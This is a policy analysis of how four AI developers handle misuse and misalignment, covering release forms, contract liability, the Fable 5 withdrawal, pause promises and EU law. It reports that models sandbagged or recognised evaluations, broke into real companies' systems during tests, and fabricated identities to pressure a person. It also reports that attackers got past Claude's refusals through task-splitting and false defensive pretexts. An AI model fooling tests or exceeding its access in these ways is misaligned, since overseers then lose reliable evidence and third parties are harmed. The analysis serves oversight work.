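People who want to do harm already exist, and testers can measure how much a model helps them, as in the trial with Larch's novices. Developers can learn from past attempts at misuse, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic misalignment. Protection against misuse can also help with misalignment. Google points out that security against theft of a model's weights also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out.

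In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that in the second case the AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decisions. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be doing defensive security work.

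Neither campaign required a model with aims of its own, which supports Amazon's and Google's emphasis on misuse. The campaigns are harder to reconcile with Meta's doctrine. Anthropic could detect them because it hosted the model and could see how customers used it. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer could not have seen what they were doing. Claude also did roughly what Zuckerberg wants an agent to do, pursuing its user's goals within limits, and the attackers needed only a false story to get past those limits.

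Microsoft's doctrine has a similar problem. Suleyman wants AI that stays subordinate to people, and Claude was subordinate to the spies.

### The case for putting misalignment first

A misuse test is accurate only if the model performs as well as it can. If a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly, the developer would release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. Misalignment could therefore invalidate the tests that protection against misuse depends on.

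It could also ruin tests of the model's own conduct. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would sabotage its work if nobody were watching. The developer runs a test that a trustworthy model always passes and a saboteur passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is a saboteur falls to about 2%. But if a saboteur recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 92% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only from 10% to about 9%.

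Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* from April 2026. Meta then checked 20 evaluations and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or affected the decision to launch. Most came from outside organisations that had published their test materials, so Muse Spark may have recognised them from its training data.

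In Meta's own tests of dangerous abilities, Muse Spark almost never wrote that it suspected a test, and Meta found too little evidence to conclude that it was underperforming on purpose. This is good news, but the evidence covers only one model and relies on that model writing down its suspicions. Meta concedes that a sufficiently strategic model could make a whole set of results look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone can't rule this out.

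The model that mentions tests most often may not be the best at detecting them. When Meta prompted models to judge whether they were in an evaluation, Muse Spark scored 42.9 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4. A model that detected a test without mentioning it would be harder to study than one that mentioned it.

Test awareness also makes good results hard to interpret. On the test of misaligned behaviour by agents, where Meta would accept at most 50%, Muse Spark scored 47.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The scores can't show whether those two models are better behaved or recognised a well-known test.

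These problems affect Google most, because responsible scaling depends on accurate measurements. Retraining a model on the dangerous task partly solves this, since it is harder for a model to hide an ability that its developers are training it to use. Meta does this before open releases. Meta's framework also lists evaluation awareness as an ability that could lead to loss of control, and includes a scenario in which a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use.

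### When models entered real companies' systems

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, for giving the model internet access (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). The model then exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, though Meta had not publicly confirmed this, according to the AI Incident Database's *muse spark 1.1*.

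On 18 September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the protected systems of three companies during a test in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In one run the model tried passwords repeatedly until it got in, and in two others it used login details it found in public repositories. Irregular ran these tests too. The name it invented for the target company overlapped with a real internet domain, and some of the test environments had internet access by mistake.

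Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that the incidents caused no damage. Google also said it did not consider the behaviour misalignment. OpenAI's earlier incident was worse in one respect, because two of its models escaped a secure test environment before breaching the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

Google has a reasonable argument. Nobody intended Gemini to enter a real company's system, the model seems to have been wrong about where it was, and the fact that it stopped counts in its favour. Still, it guessed passwords before it had established who owned the system. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on how carefully a model should check a target before attacking it. Google was also judging its own model.

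Ortutay reported that during cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, an AI agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute had turned off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately allowed internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain the agent's behavior. But the agent may still have thought the person was part of the exercise.

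These incidents both support Microsoft's doctrine and show a weakness in it. A working block on internet access would have prevented the break-ins at Meta and Google, whatever the models' values. But containment depends on people setting it up correctly, and in both cases they left a connection open without noticing.

The other companies' rules also don't clearly cover the incidents. Google's safeguards against misalignment apply to external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, and a test by a contractor may count as neither. Meta's April framework listed the loss of ability to contain AI among the dangers it was still learning to measure. Amazon reported no such incident in its two published evaluations, but its framework has no rules for keeping a model confined during a test.

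Standard misuse tests make this problem worse, because testers remove the model's refusals, turn off filters and give it hacking tools. If the danger comes from the model itself, that is the riskiest way to run it. Even a company that worries only about misuse therefore needs protection against misalignment during these tests. The senator raised this point in the letter by questioning how Meta authorises weaker guardrails during evaluations.

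### What would settle the question

Developers could replay these incidents to tell mistakes from misalignment. Testers would confine the model so that no attack could leave the machine, then run the same task many times, varying only how strong the evidence was that the target was real, from weak to nearly conclusive. If the rate of attacks fell from 60% to 2% as the evidence grew stronger, the model probably made the original break-in because it thought the target wasn't real. If the rate fell only to 50%, the model was attacking for some other reason. Google could run this experiment on Gemini and publish the results, which would be better evidence than its own judgement that the behaviour was not misalignment.

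A useful way to address test awareness is to compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Companies have the records for this because their employees use these models every day. They could publish how often a model exceeded its permissions at work and how often they confirmed serious misuse by customers. Outsiders could then see which problem was more common and which was growing faster. Meta promises reports on the risks of internal use, but it will send the summaries to authorities "as appropriate" and has not committed to publishing them.

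Neither kind of evidence would reveal a model that behaved well until it had one rare opportunity to do serious harm. Even a company that considers misuse more likely should guard against misalignment first, because its employees and testers use a model before its customers do. Amazon sets conditions only for public release, so its safeguards would come too late to cover this internal use.

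## Who bears the risk when a model is hosted, shared through a cloud or released openly

A developer's ability to deal with misuse or a newly found flaw depends on how it released the model. The table shows who can act under each form of release and who usually bears the losses.

| | Hosted | Cloud-shared | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Developer | Mainly the cloud provider; customers can watch their own users | Whoever runs the copy |
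| Repair a flaw | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer and provider together | Developer can publish a new version, but users choose whether to install it |
| Cut off a user | Developer | Provider or developer; customers can cut off their own users | Nobody, if the user has a copy |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Developer or provider | Nobody |
| Pay a third party's claim, under typical contracts | Customer, if it broke the rules of use | Customer, if it broke the rules of use | User, sometimes even if it followed the rules |

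### Who can watch and who can act

In its guidance for cloud customers, Microsoft divides an AI service into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it and the way people use it. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft runs the whole application, including its safety systems. On Azure AI it shares responsibility with the customer, who may tune the model and build it into other software. This division covers only Microsoft and the customer, but a cloud sale often involves a third party, the developer whose model the cloud company is selling.

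Amazon and Anthropic have had to settle which of them monitors customers for misuse. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went on sale through Amazon's Bedrock platform in June 2026, customers had to let AWS pass their requests and the model's answers to Anthropic. Anthropic required 30 days of records and human review, because some misuse shows up only across many exchanges. But businesses had chosen Bedrock partly because their data stayed inside Amazon's cloud, and the security analysts at Securosis complained that "the neutrality is gone".

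AWS has since taken over the job. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps Fable requests and answers for up to 30 days, may review them and does not share them with Anthropic. It keeps no such records for an older Claude model, Opus 4.8. Some large customers can use Fable without retention until the end of 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

The new arrangement protects customers' secrets better, but Anthropic now depends on AWS to notice misuse of Anthropic's own model. If each platform that sells a model investigates only users who send at least five suspicious requests in a month, an attacker who needs twelve can send four through each of three platforms without being investigated. A developer that saw all the traffic would catch this. Anthropic does try to keep its conditions uniform. AWS (2026) announced that Anthropic had classed the later Fable 5.1 as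 a "Covered Model", with extra rules on retention, safety review and access wherever it is sold.

AWS may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or ignores its questions, and Anthropic reserves a similar right in its own terms. But if the customer has built an application with thousands of users, neither company can easily see who is using it. Under the service terms that AWS published in May 2026, the original developer cannot access a customer's retrained version of its model on Bedrock.

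Cloud companies also run open-weight models for customers who don't want to run their own machines. AWS keeps suspicious requests to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, but exempts the open gpt-oss models. Monitoring the gpt-oss models more closely would achieve little, because an attacker who expected scrutiny could run the same model elsewhere.

### Who pays

These companies' customer contracts rely heavily on indemnities, promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages. AWS promises to defend customers who use its own Nova models if someone claims that the output infringes intellectual property, and sets no limit on what it will pay. Customers can lose this protection if they switch off the filters or retrain the model, and ConductAtlas shows these exclusions still in place in the October 2026 version. Microsoft makes a similar promise to Azure OpenAI customers who keep certain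 filters on and test their applications, according to its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Copilot customers don't have to meet those conditions, because Microsoft controls Copilot's safety systems.

These indemnities don't cover cyberattacks or weapons, the harms that the companies' safety frameworks address. AWS tells customers that its AI services are not intended for critical systems where a failure could kill people, and makes customers responsible for any liability if they use them there.

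Under Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic also covers intellectual property claims. For most other losses, neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither owes anything for lost profits. A customer that spends $2,000 a month and suffers $5 million in damage could therefore recover at most $24,000. But if the customer or its users break Anthropic's usage policy and a third party sues Anthropic, the customer must cover Anthropic's costs without limit.

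Under the model terms that Microsoft publishes, businesses that use Meta's Llama 3 and 4 models through Microsoft's cloud must indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to that use, even if they followed every rule. Customers of the French developer Mistral have to do this only if they break the terms, and Mistral covers intellectual property claims in return. Meta argues for openness as a way to spread power, but its Llama terms also shift liability to users, who are often much less able to pay than Meta.

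All of these contracts allocate losses among people who chose to buy or use a model. A town that loses its water in a cyberattack has signed none of them, so their liability caps don't limit what it can claim. It may be able to sue the attacker, the developer or a company in between, and statutes may impose other duties. But first it has to find out who was responsible and prove that a model made a difference. Records kept by a developer or cloud provider would help, but if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no sign that a model was involved.

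Indemnities don't solve this problem, because they are worth only what the person who gave them can pay. A criminal who uses a model to attack a water plant breaks the usage policy and owes the developer an indemnity, but the developer is unlikely to collect it.

### The same flaw in three versions of Larch

Suppose three months after Larch's release, a researcher finds that it can break into a common type of pump controller, an ability its developer's tests missed. The researcher tells the developer on a Monday morning.

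If Larch is hosted, the developer searches its records for conversations about the controller, finds four suspicious accounts and closes them. By evening, a filter blocks the topic for everyone. Anyone who already has working attack code still has it, but Larch won't write any more.

If Larch is sold through a cloud, the developer can write the filter just as quickly, but it needs the cloud provider's help to find out who has already used the ability. Some customers have arranged for the provider to keep no records. If records cover 60% of the traffic and six attackers have used Larch independently, there is about a 5% chance (0.6^6) that the records include all six. One suspicious account belongs to a software company with 10,000 users, and only the company can tell which of them sent the requests. The provider could suspend the company, but that would also cut off the innocent users, so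 it writes to the company instead and gets an answer on Wednesday.

If Larch is open-weight, the developer can take the file off its website and publish a version without the ability, but attackers will keep the old version. They might learn from a public warning that it is worth keeping. The best remaining option is to repair the pumps, so the developer quietly contacts the manufacturer and the water companies. If they fix 5% of the remaining vulnerable controllers each week, 60% will still be vulnerable after ten weeks. The people most exposed are residents who have never used Larch and can't install the repair themselves.

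The open version does have one advantage that week, because a water company that has downloaded Larch can test its own pumps on Monday afternoon, while the new filter may block the same test on the hosted version. The developer of a hosted model can get around this by giving an unfiltered version to defenders it trusts, but a small water company may not be among them.

### Whether open-weight safeguards survive retraining

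Open release would be much safer if retraining could not remove the safeguards developers build into a model's weights. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented in 2025, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined early defences that were supposed to withstand retraining and found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the order of the training examples, could defeat them.

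Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training text and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on such material, using up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the existing safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

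This is encouraging, but a filtered model could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Meta's Muse Spark Open is also more than 100 times as large as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed. Filtering would probably be much harder for cyberattacks than for biology, because finding flaws in software is part of ordinary programming, and removing everything useful to a hacker would make a model poor at coding.

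Supporters of openness can accept all this and still argue that a particular release adds little risk. OpenAI researchers tested this for gpt-oss by deliberately retraining it to be dangerous. They found that the retrained model might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. That finding is a good reason to publish such a model, and a better one than its trained refusals.

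But the developer makes the comparison before an open release and cannot act on a later comparison. If it has a 90% chance of judging each release correctly, it has only a 35% chance of judging ten in a row correctly (0.9^10). If the model is hosted, the developer can correct its mistakes.

Openness also protects users from the developer and from governments. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from a hospital's security team in the middle of an attack. Customers of a hosted model, by contrast, lost access overnight in June 2026.

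### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold Fable 5 through their clouds.

Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the Treasury Secretary about it, according to Constantin's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). Reuters had a single anonymous source,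 who described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Amazon would not confirm this, but said governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Amazon's role in finding the bypass is well established, but the accounts of Jassy's role come from anonymous sources.

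On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it, under export control rules, to stop any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. It also asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions", AWS told customers that night in a status notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

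Three days after launch, an order about foreigners had resulted in the model's worldwide withdrawal. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

Anthropic argued that the finding didn't justify the order. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. They included Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. This is the marginal-risk argument again, now used to defend a closed model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. Researchers at the Commerce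 Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong.

The government had some reason for caution. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 differed from it only in its safeguards. If the bypass had unlocked those abilities, waiting a week for better evidence could have been dangerous. But officials could have asked for the comparison with other models before issuing the order instead of in the two weeks after it.

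#### How it ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic planned to restore it on its own platforms first, but a developer had it running on Bedrock that same day, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

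Anthropic had made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and address them in his letter lifting the restrictions.

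Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would flag more harmless coding requests, making the model less useful to customers. If users send a million coding requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and a filter stops 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the others, it will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile for people who could be victims of an attack, but the programmers whose legitimate requests are blocked get little of the benefit.

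Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have given both sides a better basis for discussion on 12 June than a letter without details.

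#### Power and exposure in the cloud

Amazon was in an unusual position because it sold Fable 5, owned part of the company that made it, built competing models and had researchers who tested it. A cloud provider that tests other companies' models is a useful check on developers, who have a commercial reason to play down flaws, though the provider can have a commercial reason to exaggerate them. There was no agreed procedure for deciding how serious a flaw had to be before Amazon reported it to the government, or whether it should tell Anthropic first.

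Customers had no part in any of these decisions. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for any resulting losses. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost the model for nearly three weeks, with no compensation under those terms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might also need their own export controls if foreign employees used internal tools built on such a model. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher quoted by Reuters, called the order "not well thought-out" because it affected allied countries as well as adversaries.

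Bedrock customers could still switch to another model on the platform, since AWS left the others running. InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had agreed to share data with Anthropic during the three days of sales to restore their earlier settings.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, its customers could have kept working, but the order would have come too late to recall the copies. By Anthropic's account, the recall did little for potential victims, because attackers could get the same help from other models. If the flaw had been more serious, the ability to recall the model would have mattered far more to people who had never used it.

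## Which promises bind, and which leave a way out

Withdrawing a model, where that is possible, doesn't undo an attack that has already happened. The public therefore depends on what a company has promised to do before it releases a dangerous model, or before it finishes building one. All four companies have made such promises, but some are worded so loosely that a company could hardly break them.

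A promise constrains a company if it meets five conditions:

- Someone can observe the event that triggers it.
- The company has stated what it will then do.
- Someone other than the product's owner makes the decision.
- Outsiders could detect a breach.
- A breach would cost the company something.

Suppose Larch's developer promises not to release any version that lets more than six of forty novices break into the replica water plant. An outside laboratory will run the trial and publish the result, and the developer will forfeit a $50 million deposit if it breaks the promise. Five novices succeeded with the safeguards on, so the developer can offer the model as a hosted product. Fourteen succeeded with the safeguards off, so publishing the weights would publicly break the promise.

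If the developer promised only that it would not release Larch without "appropriate safeguards", the wording of Amazon's central commitment, it could decide that refusal training was appropriate and publish the weights. Nobody could prove that it had broken its promise.

### The promises compared

| Promise | Observable trigger | Stated action | Independent decision | Detectable breach | Costly breach |
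|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: release only at low or medium risk | For three of five capabilities | Yes | Partly | Partly | Some |
| Microsoft: pause development and release if it can't reduce a risk enough | No | Yes | Not stated | No | Little |
| Meta: release only at moderate risk or lower | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly; best for open models | Some |
| Meta: keep developing a critical model only if the risk is acceptable | Partly | Yes | No | No | Little |
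| Google: release only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Partly | Partly | Not stated | Partly | Some |
| Google: keep developing a critical model only if its security is adequate | Partly | Partly | Not stated | No | Little |
| Amazon: release only with appropriate safeguards | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Some |
| Amazon: pause development | No promise | No promise | No promise | No promise | No promise |

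The release promises bind more firmly than the pause promises, mainly because a release is public and other people can then test the model. Meta's promise is easiest to check when the model is open, because any skilled researcher can retrain it as Meta's testers did and measure what it can do. With a hosted model, outsiders can test what it refuses to do, but not what it could do if it didn't refuse.

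If Microsoft kept developing an unannounced model after it should have paused, its employees would know but its customers would not. Microsoft and Meta both let employees report problems anonymously and promise to protect them from retaliation. At Meta, however, the reports go not only to an internal governance team but also to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who make the decisions that an employee might want to report.

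Breaking a promise mainly damages a company's reputation, though California's requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks adds a legal risk. That requirement makes the exact wording more important. A company that has promised only "appropriate" safeguards has little to violate, so companies may choose looser wording.

### The exceptions

Google has the most explicit exceptions. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other companies' public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that the marginal risk of its own release "is likely low". This is one of several considerations, and Google doesn't list it for models that can speed up or automate AI research.

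The exception can produce odd results. Rowan, the invented Gemini model, added about 730 expected deaths over a decade without safeguards and 73 with them, compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose a rival's model without safeguards is already public and adds 700 deaths, and every group that would use Rowan could use the rival's model instead. Releasing Rowan without safeguards then adds only 30 deaths, so by this measure it looks safer than Rowan with safeguards did before the rival's release.

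Google makes a second exception for security. It recommends a security level for each critical capability, but it can accept a lower one if that level matches what other companies use for similar models, or if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Some exception for open models is unavoidable, because securing weights that Google has decided to publish would be pointless. But Google doesn't explain how it would weigh the benefits or what evidence it would need, and the exception applies even to a model that can automate AI research, for which it recommends its strongest security. Google would still have to find the risk of deploying such a model acceptable.

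Meta's exception also concerns security. When a model reaches the critical level, Meta promises to control access to the weights and prevent theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its promise for models at the high level has no such qualification, so the wording is looser for the more dangerous models. If isolating the weights properly would delay a product by six months, an executive could argue that this was not commercially practicable and choose a cheaper option.

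Meta also concedes that the access limits a critical model needs are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers can't work on a model that almost nobody may access. Yet it says to develop critical models with mitigations. These statements are consistent only if other safeguards first reduce the risk enough to make the strict limits unnecessary.

Microsoft's promise to pause over any risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" is the broadest, because it covers development as well as deployment. But Microsoft gives no general standard for "sufficiently".

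Before a release, Microsoft's executives also consider whether "the marginal benefits of a model outweigh any residual risk". Read literally, this is in addition to the requirement that the model have a low or medium rating, so a very useful model with a high rating would still fail. But Microsoft has no rating levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, so this comparison is the main test left for those two risks. An executive who expects a model to be very useful could accept a great deal of either risk without breaking a stated limit.

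Amazon's promise covers only deployment, so the company could keep training a model that it couldn't adequately protect, and use it internally.

### Who can stop a release

At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or people they delegate, make the final decision. They must also judge whether the testers made a good-faith attempt to find the most the model could do. Internal experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. An independent internal audit function and the board oversee the framework. Of the four companies, Microsoft most clearly separates the people who build models from those who judge them, though it doesn't limit who the delegates can be.

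Meta separates the roles less. Its Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, can approve a release, and he supervises the only other person who can, the Director of Alignment and Risk. An executive who wants the model to succeed can therefore decide whether it is safe enough. The board review that Zuckerberg promised would improve this if Meta wrote it into the framework and let the board block a launch.

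Google's framework has become less specific about who would approve its plans for dangerous models. Version 2.0 gave examples of the approving bodies, including an AGI Safety Council, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Version 3.1 names none. The institute also found no audit function in Google's framework and no board committee responsible for these risks.

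At Amazon, senior leaders decide whether to launch, and the chief security officer and lawyers who see the test results have no stated power to stop them.

None of the four frameworks gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a release. Outside testers such as METR can advise, and a board can ask questions, but the frameworks give neither a veto. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute records that a safety committee of OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, although OpenAI's management can overrule the company's internal safety advisers.

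It matters who decides because a company doesn't bear all the harm it might cause. Suppose a release would earn $500 million and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion, of which the company would pay $20 billion. The company's expected loss is $200 million, so the release looks profitable. The expected loss to everyone is $1 billion, twice what the company would earn. An honest executive who looked only at the company's finances would approve the release, and a director with a duty to shareholders might too. Separating the decision from the product team therefore helps less than giving it to someone with a duty to the public.

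### How companies weakened their pause promises

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger limit. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence for the report, which did not cover Microsoft or Amazon. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's original pledge to pause had depended partly on what its competitors did.

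In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. So Google never made an unconditional promise to stop. In Version 2.0, from February 2025, a response plan "may involve" putting work on hold, and Version 3.1 has no such sentence.

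Version 3.1 keeps only a list of conditions under which risk is acceptable, which Google must meet before a release. During development, however, the only requirement for a model that has reached a critical level is adequate security. Google could therefore keep training a model before finding a safe way to deploy it. This is a serious gap for misalignment because, as METR points out, developers can detect and correct some problems, such as a model that hides its aims, only during training.

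In December 2025 METR still counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting development. But the passage it quoted from version 3.0 described when Google would find a risk acceptable and didn't mention a halt. Google has since tightened the wording in one respect, changing "if, for example", which left room for other conditions, to "if" in version 3.1.

Meta's change looks larger because its 2026 framework dropped the instructions to stop developing critical models and not to release high-risk ones, and instead told staff to proceed with mitigations.

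The conditions behind the instructions changed less. METR's excerpts show that even in 2025 Meta told its staff to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, so "Do not release" left open a later release. The 2026 framework keeps that condition and requires staff to define, implement and validate the safeguards first.

For critical models, the 2025 process began with a pause. Staff would add what safeguards they could, then look for other barriers that might prevent a catastrophe. If they found any, they would add new scenarios to the framework and reassess the model, which could lower its rating. If they found none, development would wait until Meta had "identified" adequate safeguards. The 2026 framework gives two standards for continuing. In its main table, Meta allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase it doesn't define there. In its explanation,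 it requires complete risk assessments and working safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

The explanation is stricter than the 2025 rule because it requires Meta to have working safeguards, not just to know what they would be. The table is looser because it lets executives call a risk acceptable and never stop. The Future of Life Institute is therefore right that Meta gave up a clear pledge, but whether Meta's practice becomes less safe depends on which standard its executives follow. Under commercial pressure, they will be tempted to follow the looser one.

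Microsoft, by contrast, kept the sentence about pausing word for word when it revised its framework in February 2026. Amazon had not promised to pause development.

### Whether the flexibility is justified

Companies defend flexible promises partly by pointing out that the science is immature. Google writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Microsoft gives a similar reason for its qualitative thresholds. A rigid rule based on a poor test could do a lot of damage. If one new model in 20 is dangerous and a test is wrong 10% of the time, then among 100 models it will on average flag 4.5 of the five dangerous ones and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. A company that abandoned every flagged model would lose about two harmless models for each dangerous one.

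But a company that promises to pause a model need not abandon it. The company could hold each flagged model while another team ran a second test. If that test were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, 81% of the models flagged by both tests would be dangerous, compared with 32% of those flagged by the first. The second test would wrongly clear one in ten of the dangerous models that the first had caught, so the company might want a third for the worst risks. Uncertainty about tests is a good reason to pause temporarily and test more. It is a much weaker reason to let executives decide whether a warning counts, because they know no more about the test than the testers do and have more to gain from ignoring the warning.

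The other defence is that one company's restraint does little good if its competitors carry on. Google calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. This is right for some kinds of misuse, since Google's filter only inconveniences an attacker who can switch to an equally capable model without one.

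Not every attacker can switch to an unprotected model, however. If four of ten groups seeking help with a weapon lack the skill or hardware to run one, a filter on the easier product still stops those four. The argument also doesn't apply to the first company to reach a dangerous ability, because no comparable model exists yet. A delay at that point gives defenders time to prepare, even if a competitor catches up three months later.

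The argument is weakest for misalignment, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make Google's own model any less likely to tamper with Google's systems. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of a serious loss-of-control incident. The chance of at least one is 9.6%. If one developer eliminates its own risk, the chance falls to 7.8%, even if the other four change nothing. Google accepts part of this reasoning, since it leaves competitors' safeguards out of its deployment criteria for models that can automate research. But it has dropped the pause in development for these models too.

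Companies could also use conditional promises to encourage restraint. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several companies in several countries stopping at once, and none offered to go first. They didn't define what would start or end a pause, or say who would judge whether everyone had complied. A company could fix this by naming the competitors that would have to stop and the evidence it would accept that they had, and promising to stop within a set number of days once they did. Google's exceptions let it lower its protections when a competitor's are weak, but don't oblige it to raise them when a competitor's are strong.

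Some developers limit this kind of flexibility. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to another developer's release only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic needs explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised both companies' dependence on competitors, with reason, since neither rule prevents a gradual decline across the industry. Still, OpenAI's rule lets outsiders see when the company uses its exception, and Anthropic's requires someone besides its chief executive to agree. Google could adopt both rules without making any of its thresholds more rigid.

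## What European and American law requires of the four companies

Google can change the exceptions in its framework at any time, but the European Union, California and New York now have laws on the same severe risks that the companies' frameworks cover. EU law lets a regulator examine a model and order changes. The two American states mostly require a company to publish its own safety rules and follow them.

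### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer has to document its models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk also have to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Meta can't avoid these duties by publishing a model's weights, because the Act's exemption for open models doesn't cover them.

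The Act states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, gives the details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter supplies a standard form for describing a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the copyright chapter calls for companies, among other things, to follow the instructions that websites give to automated data collectors.

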